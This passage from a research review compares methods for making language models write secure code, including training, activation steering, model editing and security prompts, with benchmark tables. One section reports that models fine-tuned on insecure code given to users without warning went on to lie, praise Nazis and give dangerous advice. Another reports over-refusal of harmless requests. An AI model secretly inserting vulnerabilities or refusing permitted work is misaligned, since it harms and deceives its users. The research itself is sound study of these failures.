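| MBPP+ pass@1 | 68.5 → 64.0 → 66.4 | 75.1 → 74.9 → 74.1 |
| CodeLMSec, secure programs | 39.6 → 54.7 → 98.4 | 29.2 → 71.4 → 94.8 |
| CWEval joint score, Python only | 48.0 → 52.0 → 52.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 48.0 |
| Harmless security-related requests answered | 90.1 → 93.9 → 97.9 | 84.4 → 62.5 → 92.7 |

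General coding ability hardly changed. The 14B model gained 2.5 points on HumanEval+ and lost 2.1 on MBPP+. When Liu and colleagues changed only the way the training software selected requests, the HumanEval+ score was 78.7% instead of 82.4%, so a gain of 2.5 points is weak evidence of any effect from security training.

PurpCode was trained with rewards from CodeGuru and graded with CodeQL, so its very large gains on CodeLMSec did not come from learning to satisfy a single tool. The joint score on CWEval improved far less. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 tasks, so the 14B model gained one task and the 32B model gained two. ProSec, which does not train a separate reasoning stage, solved one more task than PurpCode on the same 14B model.

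PurpCode's measures against over-refusal seem to have worked. Rule learning alone made the 32B model refuse many harmless requests, but reinforcement learning then reduced these refusals to below their level before rule learning. SafeCoder, trained on the same 14B model, reached 97.9% on CodeLMSec but answered only 26.3% of the harmless requests and had a joint score of 20.0%.

The security gains extended beyond Python, the only language PurpCode targeted. On another benchmark, CyberSecEval, the 32B model's share of secure code rose from 74.6% to 94.3% in Python, from 48.5% to 83.0% in Java and from 56.4% to 66.1% in C. It also rose in the five other languages tested. These scores come from static analysis alone.

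An independent test found a much larger drop in working code. Patir and colleagues ran the 14B version on all 119 CWEval tasks, which cover five languages. It wrote working programs for 51.3% of the tasks, compared with 68.9% for Qwen2.5-14B, and its joint score was 30.3% instead of 41.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain a net loss of 21 working programs. The share of working programs that were secure was almost the same, at 59.0% compared with 59.8% for Qwen2.5-14B, so on these tasks the training brought no security gain to offset the loss.

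This looks like degradation that didn't show up on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, perhaps for the same reasons that SVEN's losses didn't show up on HumanEval. But the comparison isn't exact, because PurpCode started from a variant of Qwen2.5-14B built for longer inputs, and the benchmark's default settings may have left out the safety message used throughout PurpCode's training.

### How SecPI produces its training data

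*SecPI* starts with models that can already reason and uses far less data. It reports that such models can often avoid vulnerabilities when told to, but seldom think about them otherwise. The method has three steps, which train the models to think about vulnerabilities by default.

1. **Select tasks.** A language model reads programming tasks from KodCode, a large collection of synthetic exercises, and lists the weaknesses that a solution might contain. The researchers ran this filter on a tenth of the collection and kept the 1,327 tasks with at least one plausible weakness.
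2. **Generate reasoning.** A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, solves each task once. Its prompt asks it to identify possible CWEs, write working code and then make sure that the code contains none of them.
3. **Train without the instruction.** The target model learns to produce DeepSeek R1's reasoning and code from the task description alone.

Let *x* be a task, *q* the security instruction, *r* the reasoning and *s* the program. The training can be written as:

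```
(r, s) ~ P_teacher( · | x, q )
L = − log P_student( r, s | x )
```

The instruction *q* appears only in the first line, so the model learns to analyse security for any programming request. If *q* also appeared in the second line, the model would learn to analyse security when asked, which it can largely do already.

The first step filters only the tasks, not the reasoning or code that DeepSeek R1 produces. The researchers kept programs that failed tests or remained vulnerable, and they suggest better filtering as future work. The data set is small enough that training a 32-billion-parameter model costs less than $100, including the cost of generating the teacher's output.

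When the prompt named the correct weaknesses for each task, the teacher model, DeepSeek R1, skipped the search for them. Models trained on this reasoning wrote less secure code than models trained on reasoning produced without that information, even though the same prompt worked best on models without this training.

Some of the weaknesses in the SecPI data are also ordinary programming concerns. The most common is uncontrolled recursion, in which a function keeps calling itself until the program runs out of memory. Error messages that reveal too much are also frequent. As with PurpCode, the training would target better handling of these problems.

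### SecPI compared with security prompts

The researchers compared SecPI with giving models without SecPI training either a security reminder or the structured prompt from the second step. They measured general coding on programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using only those published after the models' training data ended.

Each cell gives four results: plain prompt / security reminder / structured prompt / SecPI with the plain prompt. The SecPI paper does not report pass@1 for CWEval, so the last column gives an estimate, which is the joint score divided by the secure share of working programs. A "D" marks models that learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's output.

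| Model | LiveCodeBench pass@1 (%) | CWEval joint score (%) | Secure share of working programs (%) | Estimated CWEval pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 59.4 / 57.6 / 59.4 / 52.6 | 48.2 / 54.1 / 60.7 / 62.2 | 57.5 / 66.1 / 77.6 / 87.5 | 84 / 82 / 78 / 71 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 53.2 / 54.4 / 52.3 / 55.3 | 46.9 / 41.8 / 48.1 / 54.1 | 63.4 / 62.6 / 75.7 / 85.2 | 74 / 67 / 64 / 63 |
| Qwen 14B-D | 52.0 / 46.2 / 48.5 / 45.0 | 29.6 / 31.1 / 32.9 / 37.1 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 64.7 / 75.4 | 55 / 50 / 51 / 49 |
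| Llama 70B-D | 53.8 / 52.3 / 54.7 / 55.3 | 40.8 / 45.7 / 46.7 / 49.2 | 60.9 / 68.0 / 73.4 / 79.8 | 67 / 67 / 64 / 62 |

SecPI had the highest joint score on all four models, and it also raised the score on BaxBench, a set of larger server tasks, by 1.6 to 3.6 points. But its lead over the structured prompt on CWEval was only 1.5 points for QwQ and 6.0 at most. Much of the benefit therefore comes from analysis that users can also get with the structured prompt, and SecPI's main advantage is that they don't have to ask for it.

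The estimates in the last column suggest that SecPI made all four models write fewer working programs on security-related tasks, by about 5 to 13 points. The structured prompt had a similar effect, with losses of about 3 to 10 points. A prompt cannot damage a model, so a large part of SecPI's loss is more likely to come from security measures that don't fit the task than from degradation. QwQ lost about 7 points more with SecPI than with the prompt, and degradation could explain that difference.

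SecPI lowered QwQ's LiveCodeBench score by 6.8 points and Qwen 14B-D's by 7.0. The other two models gained 1.5 and 2.1 points, which could easily be chance because each model wrote only one program per task. There was no consistent gain, although scores on contest problems with demanding tests should have risen somewhat if security reasoning made models more careful about ordinary bugs. Prompting alone can also lower these scores. With the security reminder, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 73.1% to 69.0% and o3 from 59.4% to 52.3%.

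SecPI suggests that QwQ lost ability because it had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which may make further training more damaging. This cannot explain the loss on Qwen 14B-D. When QwQ learned from its own security reasoning instead of DeepSeek R1's, it lost 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench instead of 6.8, although its joint score also rose less. Imitating another model's reasoning may therefore cause part of the loss. Training on DeepSeek R1's solutions to the same tasks without the security instruction would separate the effect of imitation from the effect of security training, but SecPI did not include this control.

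The loss also appeared early in training. QwQ's LiveCodeBench score fell from about 60% to 52% with 437 examples, and more examples improved security further without lowering the score much more.

### Held-out languages, weakness types and tasks

All of SecPI's training tasks use Python, but the security gains carried over to C, C++, JavaScript and Go. On the CWEval tasks in these languages, the joint score rose by 4.5 to 14.0 points, and the share of working programs that were secure rose by 18.5 to 31.0 points. How well SafeCoder transferred between languages depended heavily on which repair a task needed.

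The researchers also tested transfer between two groups of weaknesses: injection, such as SQL and command injection, and memory safety, which includes out-of-bounds access, integer overflow and excessive memory use. They trained QwQ on tasks from one group and tested it on the other, excluding training tasks that also had a weakness from the test group.

Training on injection raised the joint score on memory-safety tasks by 8.9 points, and training on memory safety raised the joint score on injection tasks by 24.8 points. The exact figures are doubtful, because the results table lists joint scores higher than the secure share of working programs, which is impossible, and the abstract gives the first gain as 9.9 points. Still, it is hard to explain gains in both directions as the model copying repairs from its training, since escaping a user name has little in common with checking an array's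 bounds.

The separation between the groups was probably incomplete. The researchers sorted tasks by their labels, but DeepSeek R1's reasoning often covers several weaknesses, including some that are later ruled out, so its reasoning about a memory task could mention injection. The models had also learned about both groups before SecPI, so the training may mainly have taught them to use that knowledge.

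A third experiment used training tasks with no security content. DeepSeek R1 received the same security instruction, but the tasks were either practical KodCode exercises that the filter had rejected or contest problems. These are the results for QwQ on CWEval:

| Training tasks | Joint score | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Contest problems | 45.9% | 65.0% |
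| Practical tasks without security content | 55.8% | 83.4% |
| Practical tasks with security content | 62.2% | 87.5% |

Practical tasks without security content produced most of the gain in the share of code that was secure. A model can therefore learn the habit of looking for weaknesses from tasks that contain few or none. This is strong evidence against the narrowest form of pattern avoidance.

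SecPI trains the model on reasoning about which CWEs might apply, so every type of vulnerability is a target, including those missing from the task labels. A gain on a held-out type shows that the security reasoning is general, but not that the model is more careful in other ways, such as checking its arithmetic, choosing clearer names or writing simpler functions. Nothing in the training encourages these habits. The LiveCodeBench results are the only direct test of ordinary bugs, and they show no overall improvement.

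### Length, unneeded checks and unused reasoning

Neither PurpCode nor SecPI reports how training changed the length of the reasoning or the code. Neither measures readability, complexity or how often the trained models add unneeded checks. SecPI does count security words in the reasoning. After training, QwQ mentioned security on all CWEval tasks, up from 45.5%. But every CWEval task involves a possible vulnerability. The same count on LiveCodeBench would show whether the model also brings up security in problems where it is irrelevant, such as sorting.

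A few published examples illustrate the changes. In one, a prompt asked for a logging service in Go. QwQ without SecPI training ignored any error from opening the log file. The SecPI version handled that error and also rejected messages with line breaks, which an attacker could use to forge log entries. The CWE catalogue covers poor error handling, so a model that searches for CWEs may add error handling for that reason, rather than because it writes more careful code in general.

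Another task was to read a file from a given directory in C. The SecPI version resolved the path and compared it with the directory, but it also rejected every file name containing a slash, which blocks legitimate files in subfolders. A correct comparison would have made this ban unnecessary. But this one, like GitHub's published repair, omitted the separator at the end of the directory path, so the ban did prevent access to files outside the directory.

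More discussion of security in a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee more careful code. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, gave four small code models 166 sections of software requirements and had them explain each C++ function before writing it. They changed only the opening instruction, from a plain request for C++ code to one for secure, robust and defensive code. The share of reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention rose from 7.1% to 18.1%, and they found no evidence that it rose more for requirements that involved security. The share of functions with a recognisable check rose from 23% to 39%, but at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained no check.

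Mahmud and colleagues tested a prompt rather than training, on models with at most 3 billion parameters, and their software recognised only common forms of checks. SecPI's larger models clearly act on much of their reasoning, since their working programs became more secure. Mahmud and colleagues' result is mainly a reason not to treat security reasoning as proof that the code was written carefully.

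Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a later method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. It rewards a model for secure code that stays close to its original answer in length and structure. This is meant to preserve functionality without writing tests for every task. The researchers note that most security repairs add code. A program earns the full length reward if its line count is between 30% below and 50% above the original's, and incurs a heavy penalty if it is more than 50% longer. In the constructed report-loading example, version B's path check lengthens the function from 4 lines to 6, just within the limit. Version C, with its clear error messages and careful file handling, has 11 lines and would incur the penalty.

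## Do security and general code quality share an internal basis?

Researchers can look for side effects inside a model as well as in the code it writes. If a model represents "vulnerable" and "buggy" in overlapping ways, an intervention that makes its code less vulnerable should also reduce ordinary bugs, and one that makes its code more vulnerable should add them. If the representations are separate, security can change without affecting general quality, and vice versa. Researchers have gathered relevant evidence by steering models' internal states, editing their weights and training them on deliberately insecure code.

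### Linear probes and activation steering

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations or the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and predicts "vulnerable" if the total passes a threshold. If the probe works on programs outside its training data, the hidden state contains information about vulnerability, but the model may not use that information when it writes code.

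Activation steering changes a model's hidden state while the model writes. The simplest method subtracts the average hidden state for vulnerable programs from the average for secure ones and adds the difference to the current state. For example, if the state had only two numbers and averaged (2, 5) for secure programs and (4, 1) for vulnerable ones, the steering vector would be (−2, 4). If correct programs differed from buggy ones by (4, 2), the two directions would be at right angles, because −2 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 0, and steering towards security would not move the state towards correctness. If they differed by (−1, 2), the two directions would be the same, and steering towards security would also move the state towards correctness.

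### The Mixture of Linear Corrections

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, trained one probe for each of the nine weakness types in SVEN's data. When asked whether a program was vulnerable, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right 49% of the time, even with a description of the weakness and four examples in the prompt. A probe on its hidden state was right 79% of the time. The test sets were small. Most accuracies for single weakness types are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten programs each.

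They then computed a correction vector for each type in four ways. One was the difference between the two averages, and another was the direction defined by the probe's weights. The third was a version of the probe direction learned from a compressed hidden state. The fourth used a small neural network to predict a correction from the current state. As the model writes, the probes check its hidden state *s* at every token *t*:

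```
s ← s + α(t) · Δs_j     if the probe for weakness j predicts "vulnerable"
s ← s                   otherwise
```

The factor α(t) shrinks exponentially, so the corrections mainly affect the beginning of a program. Each table cell gives the security rate on SVEN's test tasks, as measured by CodeQL, followed by pass@1 on HumanEval.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
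|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 / 70.2 | 76.8 / 79.9 | 87.8 / 78.9 |
| Difference of averages | 84.7 / 73.9 | 84.0 / 81.4 | 88.5 / 80.2 |
| Probe direction | 83.3 / 74.5 | 84.3 / 82.0 | 87.5 / 78.9 |
| Probe direction, compressed | 85.0 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 82.0 | 88.3 / 78.3 |
| Neural network | 84.9 / 70.8 | 85.7 / 81.2 | 88.0 / 82.0 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in HumanEval for the 7B model, but the two gains come from different corrections. Still, the HumanEval score rose in 10 of the 12 combinations. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happened because buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable, and they cite research on human-written software. But bugs and vulnerabilities can occur together because the code is complicated, even if a model represents them separately.

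The table gives little support to a shared direction, because the largest gains in security and HumanEval didn't occur together. The largest HumanEval gain, 4.3 points, came from a correction that slightly lowered security on the 3B model. On the 7B model, where security improved most, HumanEval rose by only 1.3 to 2.1 points.

Stronger steering also reduced correctness. When Yu and colleagues removed the decay from the probe-direction correction on the 7B model, security reached 85.8%, but the HumanEval score fell to 69.6%. When they applied the correction whether or not a probe predicted a vulnerability, the HumanEval score fell to 77.0%. If the direction led away from bugs, a stronger correction should have improved correctness, at least up to a point. This result weakens the overlap explanation but doesn't rule it out, because any large change to the hidden state can damage output.

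Chance could account for some of the improvement. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, 2.1 points is three or four tasks, and the paper gives no margins of error. The 12 comparisons share only three baseline scores, so one baseline that was low by chance would make all four corrections on that model look beneficial. HumanEval also contains few opportunities for these vulnerabilities, so false alarms probably triggered most corrections there. Adding a random vector of the same size at the same moments would show whether the security direction mattered, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't report HumanEval scores for models steered towards vulnerable code.

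### What a vulnerability direction contains

A direction learned from repaired vulnerabilities may represent more than security. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired C programs. In 87% to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along the vulnerability direction than the repaired one. But probes given a single program did poorly. The best would rank a random vulnerable program above a random secure one 64.8% of the time (AUROC 0.648). The models' hidden states therefore distinguish a vulnerable program from its repaired version much better than they separate vulnerable programs from secure ones in general.

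The direction also carried over between weakness types. When Melo and colleagues derived it from memory-safety pairs, it correctly ordered 83.9% of pairs about information disclosure. This could reflect a general representation of vulnerability. However, each pair also records a programmer's revision, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may partly capture code changes in general. Steering a model towards secure code would then also steer it towards revised code, which may well have fewer bugs. This could explain the HumanEval gains without any special link between bugs and vulnerabilities. Pairs from ordinary refactoring would help separate the two explanations, but such data is scarce for C.

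*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) tested the overlap more directly by learning separate directions for security and correctness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote Python code that risked one of five weaknesses. The security direction came from comparing secure with vulnerable programs, and the correctness direction from comparing correct with incorrect ones. CodeQL classified all the programs in the correctness comparison as secure, so a difference in security could not produce that direction.

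The two directions were close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, averaged over the model's 1,024 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens), was between −0.16 and +0.08 for every weakness type. Yan and Yao also switched off heads one at a time to find those with the most influence on each property, and the two resulting lists overlapped modestly at most. Depending on the weakness type, they shared 2 to 10 of their top 32 heads, or 16 to 25 of their top 64. Two random lists would share about 1 of 32 or 4 of 64 if drawn from all 1,024 heads. But Yan and Yao ranked only the 256 heads with the best security probes, and if the correctness list was drawn from the same 256, chance would give 4 and 16.

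They then steered the model at the influential heads. Each cell gives the percentage of programs that CodeQL flagged, then the percentage that a GPT-4.1 judge rated correct.

| Weakness type | No steering | Security only | Security and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
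| Missing certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

Steering for security alone made code more secure on four of the five vulnerability types, but correctness fell on all four. On the fifth, correctness rose by almost 20 points while security got slightly worse. If secure and correct code shared one representation, security and correctness should have improved together. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the losses in correctness were smaller, and correctness rose on two types.

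Some evidence suggests a link in the other direction. Adding correctness steering to the same security steering removed the remaining deserialization vulnerabilities and most of those involving cross-site scripting. But it slightly increased path traversal and made no difference to certificate checks. Yan and Yao also chose the steering settings on the tasks they report, so these figures are best cases.

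Yan and Yao also found that the accuracy of a head's probe was almost unrelated to how much switching off that head changed the model's preference for secure code. A probe can therefore find information about vulnerability in a head that has little influence on what the model writes.

### Model editing

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* converted 710 of SVEN's training pairs into edits, which are small, targeted changes to a model. Each edit takes the code just before a vulnerability and makes the repaired continuation more likely. The study compared three editing methods:

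- **UltraEdit** calculates a change to one late layer directly, without repeated training steps.
- **DINM** finds the neurons most relevant to the edit and trains them.
- **DEFER** leaves the original weights alone and adds a module that takes over for selected tokens.

It also tested CoSec, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to adjust token probabilities. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval at a low sampling temperature, which makes the output less random.

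| Model | Original | UltraEdit | DINM | DEFER | CoSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 38.9% | 24.0% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 46.7% | 31.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.7% | 83.0% | 76.2% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59.6% | 60.3% | 51.5% | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| CodeGen-6B | 18.6% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 11.2% | 12.4% |

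DINM, DEFER and CoSec lowered every model's pass@1. UltraEdit raised pass@1 by less than a point for four models and lowered it by 8 and 16 points for the other two. These changes didn't correspond to the changes in security. With UltraEdit, Llama-3.2-3B's security rate rose from 61.3% to 70.8% and its pass@1 hardly changed, while DeepSeek-Coder's security rate rose only 3.2 points and its pass@1 fell by a third.

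How much general coding performance the model loses depends heavily on where the edits go. By default, UltraEdit changes the part of a layer that expands the hidden state into a larger set of features. When the researchers instead edited the part that feeds results back to the rest of the model, Llama-3.1-8B's pass@1 was 20.5%, compared with 38.9% for the default edits. Both sets of edits taught the same security content, so the extra loss came from disturbing weights that the model also uses for ordinary programming.

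Many edits can do more harm than a few because their effects on unrelated code add up. If W is the original weight matrix and ΔW_i is the change from edit *i*, the edited layer treats an unrelated input *x* as follows:

```
W_edited · x = W · x + (ΔW_1 + ΔW_2 + … + ΔW_n) · x
```

A single small change rarely alters which token the model chooses, but the sum of hundreds can. The combined size of *n* changes grows roughly with the square root of *n* if they point in random directions, and in proportion to *n* if they point the same way, as edits that mostly insert similar checks might.

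An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B compared 50 edits with all 710. With DINM, 50 edits reduced pass@1 from 26.7% to 23.1% and raised security from 61.3% to 63.1%. All 710 edits reduced pass@1 to 12.8% and raised security to 70.6%. UltraEdit reached almost the same security with 710 edits and kept pass@1 at 27.1%. UltraEdit includes a normalisation step meant to keep features stable over a long series of edits. This may explain why it preserved pass@1 better than DINM on this model, but it does not explain UltraEdit's heavy losses on two others.

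The researchers' method, SafeEdit, repaired much of the damage by training a model edited with UltraEdit on general programming exercises, with a penalty for changing the edited weights. At the low temperature, this raised pass@1 by an average of 11.7 points over UltraEdit alone, and the security rate also rose. At the highest temperature, pass@1 rose by 15.5 points while the security rate fell by 3.5 points. Correctness can therefore recover substantially without a matching change in security. Ordinary examples similarly protected correctness in SafeCoder and ProSec.

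### Training on insecure code

The reverse intervention is to make a model's code less secure and see what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding requests answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming: they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

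How often models trained on insecure code give misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions selected because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models had usually learned most of the insecure coding task before they became misaligned, so learning to write vulnerable code doesn't automatically make a model misaligned more broadly.

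Betley and colleagues used two controls. One trained models on secure answers to the same requests. The other trained them on the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. They argue that an assistant appears malicious when it secretly inserts vulnerabilities, but not when it supplies them for a lesson. Because the insecure code was identical, the broader change must depend on the context in which the model learned to write it. The result is therefore weak evidence for a link between vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs, which involve no malice.

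Training on the educational control data can cause more misalignment than it first appeared to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same data. Misaligned answers were close to zero with the standard questions but rose to 7.1% when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials and a legitimate purpose. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt, and GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

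The secure-code control can't show whether learning secure code makes a model more careful. It was meant to check whether code training by itself causes misalignment. The original models almost never gave misaligned answers, so their misalignment rate had almost no room to fall. Training on secure code could halve a model's ordinary bugs without changing that rate.

A graded score leaves slightly more room for improvement. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) rated four models' answers from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

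| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

After training on secure code, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, GPT-4.1 scored about the same, and both Qwen models scored lower. The score measures how the models answer questions about ethics and power, so even a clear improvement would not show that their code handles a missing file better.

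None of these follow-ups measured ordinary bugs in the models' code. Costa and Vicente tested general knowledge and found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU after insecure-code training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) came closer by running such models on general programming tasks from MBPP and a similar collection called APPS. But it scored only how insecure the code was, and it instructed its language-model judge to treat incorrect code as acceptable. Functional tests on the same programs would have measured whether the training also affected correctness. SVEN's vulnerable prefix, a milder way to push a model toward insecure code, changed HumanEval scores by no more than 1.5 points.

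*SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) reports that security can also get worse without a loss of correctness. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on online comments that contained no code. Training on toxic comments increased vulnerabilities in the models' code by 34% in relative terms, more than twice the effect of harmless comments. The models still solved at least as many HumanEval tasks as before.

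Security and correctness can therefore each change without the other, which is hard to reconcile with a single internal measure of code quality. A weaker link is still possible, since correctness steering sometimes reduced vulnerabilities in Yan and Yao's experiments. But a gain in security alone is no reason to expect fewer ordinary bugs, and these experiments did not measure readability or error handling.

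## A security-focused system prompt: correctness, length and complexity

Side effects are simpler to test with prompts than with steering or training, because prompts leave the model unchanged. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same Python tasks under two system messages (standing instructions that precede the user's request), one of which asked for secure code. The security message had no clear effect on how many programs worked, but it made every model's code longer and more complex.

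### What the security message asks for

The standard message gives the model a persona. The security message adds the word "security-conscious" to that persona, tells the model to prioritise security and lists five practices:

- validate all inputs
- avoid Python's `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code
- use the `secrets` module for random values
- sanitise external data
- handle errors without exposing the program's internals

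Input validation and error handling are therefore targets. The message doesn't mention length, branching or style, so changes in these count as spillover, although some follow almost automatically from the targets. Rejecting bad input, for example, takes extra lines and at least one branch. The message also contains no instruction to reduce ordinary bugs, so a rise in correctness would have been the best evidence of broad carefulness in this experiment.

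### Correctness

The 185 tasks cover ten categories, from algorithms and text processing to databases and cryptography. Siddeeq and colleagues split each task's tests into a public half and a hidden half. The model receives the task description, the function's signature and the first 80 lines of the public tests, which nearly always cover all of them. If its program fails the public tests, the model receives the error report and has one attempt to repair the code. The final program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test.

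One of the researchers audited tasks that a colleague had written and found that in 28 of the first 138, the tests required behaviour that the description didn't mention. A program could be unfairly penalised by such tests for checking its input, so correcting them was particularly important for this comparison.

| Model | Correct, standard message | Correct, security message | Change in tasks solved |
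|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.3% | 75.1% | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 89.7% | +5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.9% | 98.4% | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8% | 94.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | 95.7% | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 97.8% | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 91.4% | 0 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and the largest is GPT-4o's gain of 2.7 percentage points. Together, the models solved 1,194 of 1,295 tasks with the standard message and 1,189 with the security message.

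The experiment could still have missed a small loss. After correction for seven comparisons, a model's loss would have been significant only if it lost at least nine tasks and gained none, a drop of 4.9 points. The hidden tests are also imperfect. They caught 74.8% of the 4,008 small faults that the researchers inserted into the reference solutions, although some of the faults they missed may not have changed what the program does.

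The repair step may also have hidden some failures on the first attempt. A model could add an overly strict input check, then remove it after a test failed. Repair raised correctness by at most 3.8 points across the 14 combinations of model and message, so it can't have hidden a larger loss. The largest gain was for GPT-4o with the standard message, where first attempts were correct on 83.2% of tasks. GPT-4o's first attempts with the security message must therefore have been correct on at least 85.9%, so repair didn't hide a loss for this model. For GPT-4o-mini, repair fixed four programs on the hidden tests but broke three others.

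The visible tests may have hidden more failures caused by unsuitable checks than the repairs did, because the models were given the tests before writing any code. For example, a test that calls a function with an empty list and expects zero shows that the function should accept empty lists. A developer who supplies only a description might therefore see more such failures.

### A correctness loss caused by the output limit

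Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 91.4% of the tasks with either the security message or the standard message when Siddeeq and colleagues let every model write up to 16,384 tokens per response. In an earlier version of the experiment, it had appeared to do clearly worse with the security message, solving only 83.8%. That version limited five of the seven models, including Gemini, to 1,024 tokens per response, and 36 responses contained code that Python couldn't parse.

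The 7.6-point difference amounts to 14 tasks. The security message makes Gemini's programs about 50% longer, so they are more likely to hit a tight length limit. A program cut off in the middle of a function usually fails every test, so the difference came from the limit, not from a loss of programming ability.

Any study of hardening can have this problem if its output limit is too low. The problem is especially likely with models that write a security analysis before their code, as PurpCode and SecPI train them to do. Researchers can check for it by recording why each response ended. In the final version of CodeAssay, every response ended because the model had finished.

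### Length and complexity

Siddeeq and colleagues compared code quality only on tasks that every setup in the comparison had solved. This avoids rewarding the kind of code removal that Dai and colleagues found, but it also leaves out the harder tasks and any program that the security message broke. The figures below come from the 120 tasks that all seven models solved with both messages.

The table gives the average number of logical lines per program and the mean cyclomatic complexity. A logical line is a single statement, so blank lines and comments don't count.

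| Model | Logical lines | Change | Mean complexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.2 → 19.8 | +22% | 4.93 → 6.60 | +34% |
| GPT-4o | 16.4 → 18.9 | +15% | 4.80 → 5.83 | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.5 → 32.3 | +58% | 5.45 → 8.08 | +48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5 → 28.0 | +37% | 5.50 → 7.81 | +42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6 → 28.4 | +38% | 5.76 → 8.43 | +46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.0 → 35.9 | +99% | 5.19 → 7.41 | +43% |
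| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1 → 31.3 | +48% | 5.76 → 9.17 | +59% |

Claude Sonnet 5's programs nearly doubled in length, growing by 17.9 lines from an average of 18.0 (99%), and their mean complexity rose by 2.22 from 5.19 (43%). GPT-4o's programs changed least, growing by 2.5 lines from an average of 16.4 (15%), while their mean complexity rose by 1.03 from 4.80 (21%).

The researchers tested the message's effect on each model using all the tasks that model had solved with both messages, a larger set than the 120. The increases in length and complexity were significant for every model (p < 0.001). Each model wrote only one scored program per task and message, but random variation between runs is unlikely to have lengthened the code of all seven. The two newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, added the most lines, perhaps because they follow such instructions more thoroughly.

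Mean complexity understates the change in Claude Sonnet 5's programs because it averages over each program's functions, and moving checks into small helper functions can keep that average down. The average complexity of each program's most complex function rose 59%, from 5.47 to 8.72. With the standard message, it was only slightly above mean complexity. The gap was wider with the security-focused prompt, which suggests that the model split more programs into several functions.

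Giving a model a persona doesn't always make its code more complex. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) found that a non-security persona lowered the pass rate but improved the code's scores on maintainability measures, which include complexity. The growth in CodeAssay therefore more likely comes from the security content.

### Style violations

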